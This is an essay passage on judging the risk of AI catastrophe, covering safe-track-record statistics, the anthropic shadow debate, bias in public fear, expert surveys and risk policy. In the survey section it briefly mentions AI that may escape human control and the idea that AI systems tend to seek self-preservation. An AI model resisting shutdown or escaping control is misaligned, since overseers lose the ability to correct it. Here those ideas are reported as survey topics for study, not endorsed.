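Suppose an AI system has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe each time someone uses it. The chance of n safe uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, this is about 5%, and it is lower still if p is higher. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 safe uses, for example, the bound is 0.3%.

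After a billion safe uses, the upper bound is three catastrophes per billion uses. If people use AI a billion times a week, that still allows for an average of three catastrophes a week. In general, n safe trials can't rule out an average of three failures in the next n. So at this level of confidence, a year without a catastrophe can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one in the following year, however many people used AI.

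Counting years instead of uses gives a similar result. ChatGPT has been available for about four years. If each year carried the same risk, four safe years would put the upper bound at about 53% a year (3/n is too rough for so few trials, so the equation has to be solved exactly). The 81 years since the last nuclear attack put the bound for another at about 3.6% a year. These figures are upper bounds rather than estimates, and the risk could be far lower, since a danger that didn't exist would produce the same records.

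In financial markets, a long run of good results can hide the risk of a catastrophe. Yudkowsky cites Nassim Taleb's account of a trader who went six years without a bad quarter and made nearly $80 million, then lost $300 million in one catastrophe. Twenty-four good quarters were weak evidence of safety, because the chance of a bad one could still have been as high as about 12% per quarter.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are alike. AI trials aren't, because developers keep releasing more capable models and letting them do more without supervision. Safe conversations with a chatbot in 2023 are weak evidence that an agent that can work on its own for a day is safe. The trials aren't independent either, because a billion people share a small number of models and mostly use them for ordinary tasks. A flaw that appears only in unusual conditions could be present in every copy of a model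 without any of those people noticing.

The safe record so far disproves some predictions, such as that the chatbots of 2023 would cause a catastrophe within a year or two. But many warnings are about systems much more capable than people, and both those who give these warnings and those who reject them would expect weaker systems to have been safe.

### Whether survival is evidence of safety

No one could look back on human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes historical records misleading about events that could have wiped out humanity.

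Their main example can be illustrated with 1,000 imaginary planets. In a given million years, each has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption. People survive on about 50 of the other 500. That leaves about 550 planets with people, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true rate of 50% is about 5.5 times what the survivors see. If every eruption were fatal, survivors would never find one in their past, whatever the true rate. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past disasters that no one could be alive to observe.

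Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that this argument fails to count human survival as evidence. The more often deadly eruptions happen, the less likely anyone is to survive long enough to study them.

Suppose people find one eruption in the last 11 periods of a million years, and want to know whether the true rate is 50% per period or one in 11:

- Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times more likely at the lower rate.
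- Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times more likely at the higher rate. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed.
- Taken together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1.

The two effects of deadliness cancel out, so the answer is the same as it would be if eruptions never killed anyone. The survivors can trust the frequency of eruptions they see if the record is long enough.

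Thomas argues that people can learn about extinction risk from Earth's survival, even though they couldn't have observed their own extinction. Thomas imagines a Martian who faces no risk of extinction and studies Earth from a distance. The Martian could have found a dead planet, so Earth's survival is clearly evidence for her. A human with the same records knows everything relevant that she knows, and should reach the same conclusion. Thomas accepts that this argument depends on contested views about how people should reason about their own existence.

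A diet study illustrates the disagreement. A researcher who seeks out 100-year-olds and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack learns nothing about their diet. If the researcher had picked them at random when they were young, their survival would count in the diet's favor. Ćirković and colleagues treat humanity's past more like the first study. Under Thomas's calculation, which seems right for the volcano example, the past is more like the second.

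The dispute matters less for AI than it might appear. Ćirković and colleagues dealt mainly with natural hazards, and noted that the distant past generally provides little evidence about dangers people create. The anthropic shadow is also small for disasters that most civilisations would survive. If the chance of surviving an eruption were 90%, the true eruption rate would be about 1.06 times the observed one. Even if Thomas is right that survival is good evidence, people have survived only a few years of capable AI, and the systems have kept changing.

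### Why a biased belief can still be true

Suppose a film raises someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 10%. If the true chance is 1%, the film has made the estimate less accurate. If it is 20%, the estimate is now more accurate but still too low. An experiment could measure the eight-point change, but not whether it made the estimate more accurate.

Yudkowsky ends the chapter with a similar warning. People can learn how often asteroids hit the Earth only from astronomy and the historical record, not from a critic's judgment that a novel about an asteroid strike is extreme and apocalyptic. People who know some psychology are tempted to dismiss an argument by diagnosing whoever makes it, especially when they lack the technical knowledge to check the argument itself.

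Biases do affect how much anyone should learn from other people's feelings. If films would have frightened the public whether or not AI was dangerous, public fear is poor evidence of danger. Public calm can be equally poor evidence of safety. In a well-known series of experiments, 75% of people who were alone in a room when smoke came in left to report it. Only 10% did when two other people in the room, who were working for the researchers, deliberately ignored the smoke. People who are unsure whether AI is an emergency may also be taking one another's calm as a sign that it isn't.

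A critic who wants to show that AI is less dangerous than people think has to argue about AI itself rather than about why people fear it. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, for example, argues that predictions of rapidly self-improving AI rest on implausible assumptions about growth. If that is right, it weakens one important reason for fear, whatever made people afraid.

### Experts as a yardstick

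Judging whether public fear is excessive requires an independent estimate of the risk. Psychologists could use official statistics for causes of death, but for AI they have only expert opinion, which varies widely. Field cites the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. The American public's median estimate of about 15% for extinction is far too high if LeCun is right and far too low if Yampolskiy is.

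In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think that a 2% risk deserves serious work and that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

Much of the disagreement was about what future AI will be like. Some respondents saw it as a tool that people can control, and others as an agent that may escape human control. Safety researchers strongly rejected the claim that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly (an average of 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5), while other academics were close to neutral (2.9).

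Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation), and people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to read about it. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

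Karanam reports on a much larger survey, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Another 4% named aligning or controlling AI. Karanam calls the results a corrective to media hype, and they do show that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. But the answers, like those to open questions in public polls, don't show how likely people think extinction is. Both surveys predate the advances of 2026, which may have changed some researchers' minds.

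Experts with relevant training can still make badly wrong estimates. Yudkowsky describes a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of including the answer, and none of the ranges did. Engineers can test such predictions by building an embankment, but no one can safely test predictions of AI catastrophe by causing one.

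### Whether public fear should guide policy

Slovic concluded in 1987 that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes to risk. On this view, lay people's concerns besides deaths, such as fairness and control, are legitimate, and officials should listen to the public as well as correct it.

Sunstein drew the opposite lesson from probability neglect. He wanted governments to rely on experts' analysis of risks, costs and benefits, even when frightened voters demand something else.

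Sunstein's case for deferring to experts is strongest where they have good data, as with road accidents or common pollutants. Experts disagree about the risk from AI, so a government that wants to defer to them first has to choose which ones to follow. Slovic's case is strongest on questions that experts have no special authority to answer, such as whether a few companies should expose everyone to a risk without asking. Someone can object to that even if they accept an estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 1%. But the objection doesn't make public estimates of the probability more accurate.

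Some policies can be judged without settling the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people, and a safety rule would cut the chance of it by a tenth but do as much harm as 1,000 deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines. Judged by expected deaths, the rule is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above one in 100,000, so people who put it at 0.5% and people who put it at 99% should both support the rule. If the rule did as much harm as 10 million deaths, the threshold would be 10%, and they would disagree. In practice, estimating how much a rule would reduce the risk may be as hard as estimating the risk itself.
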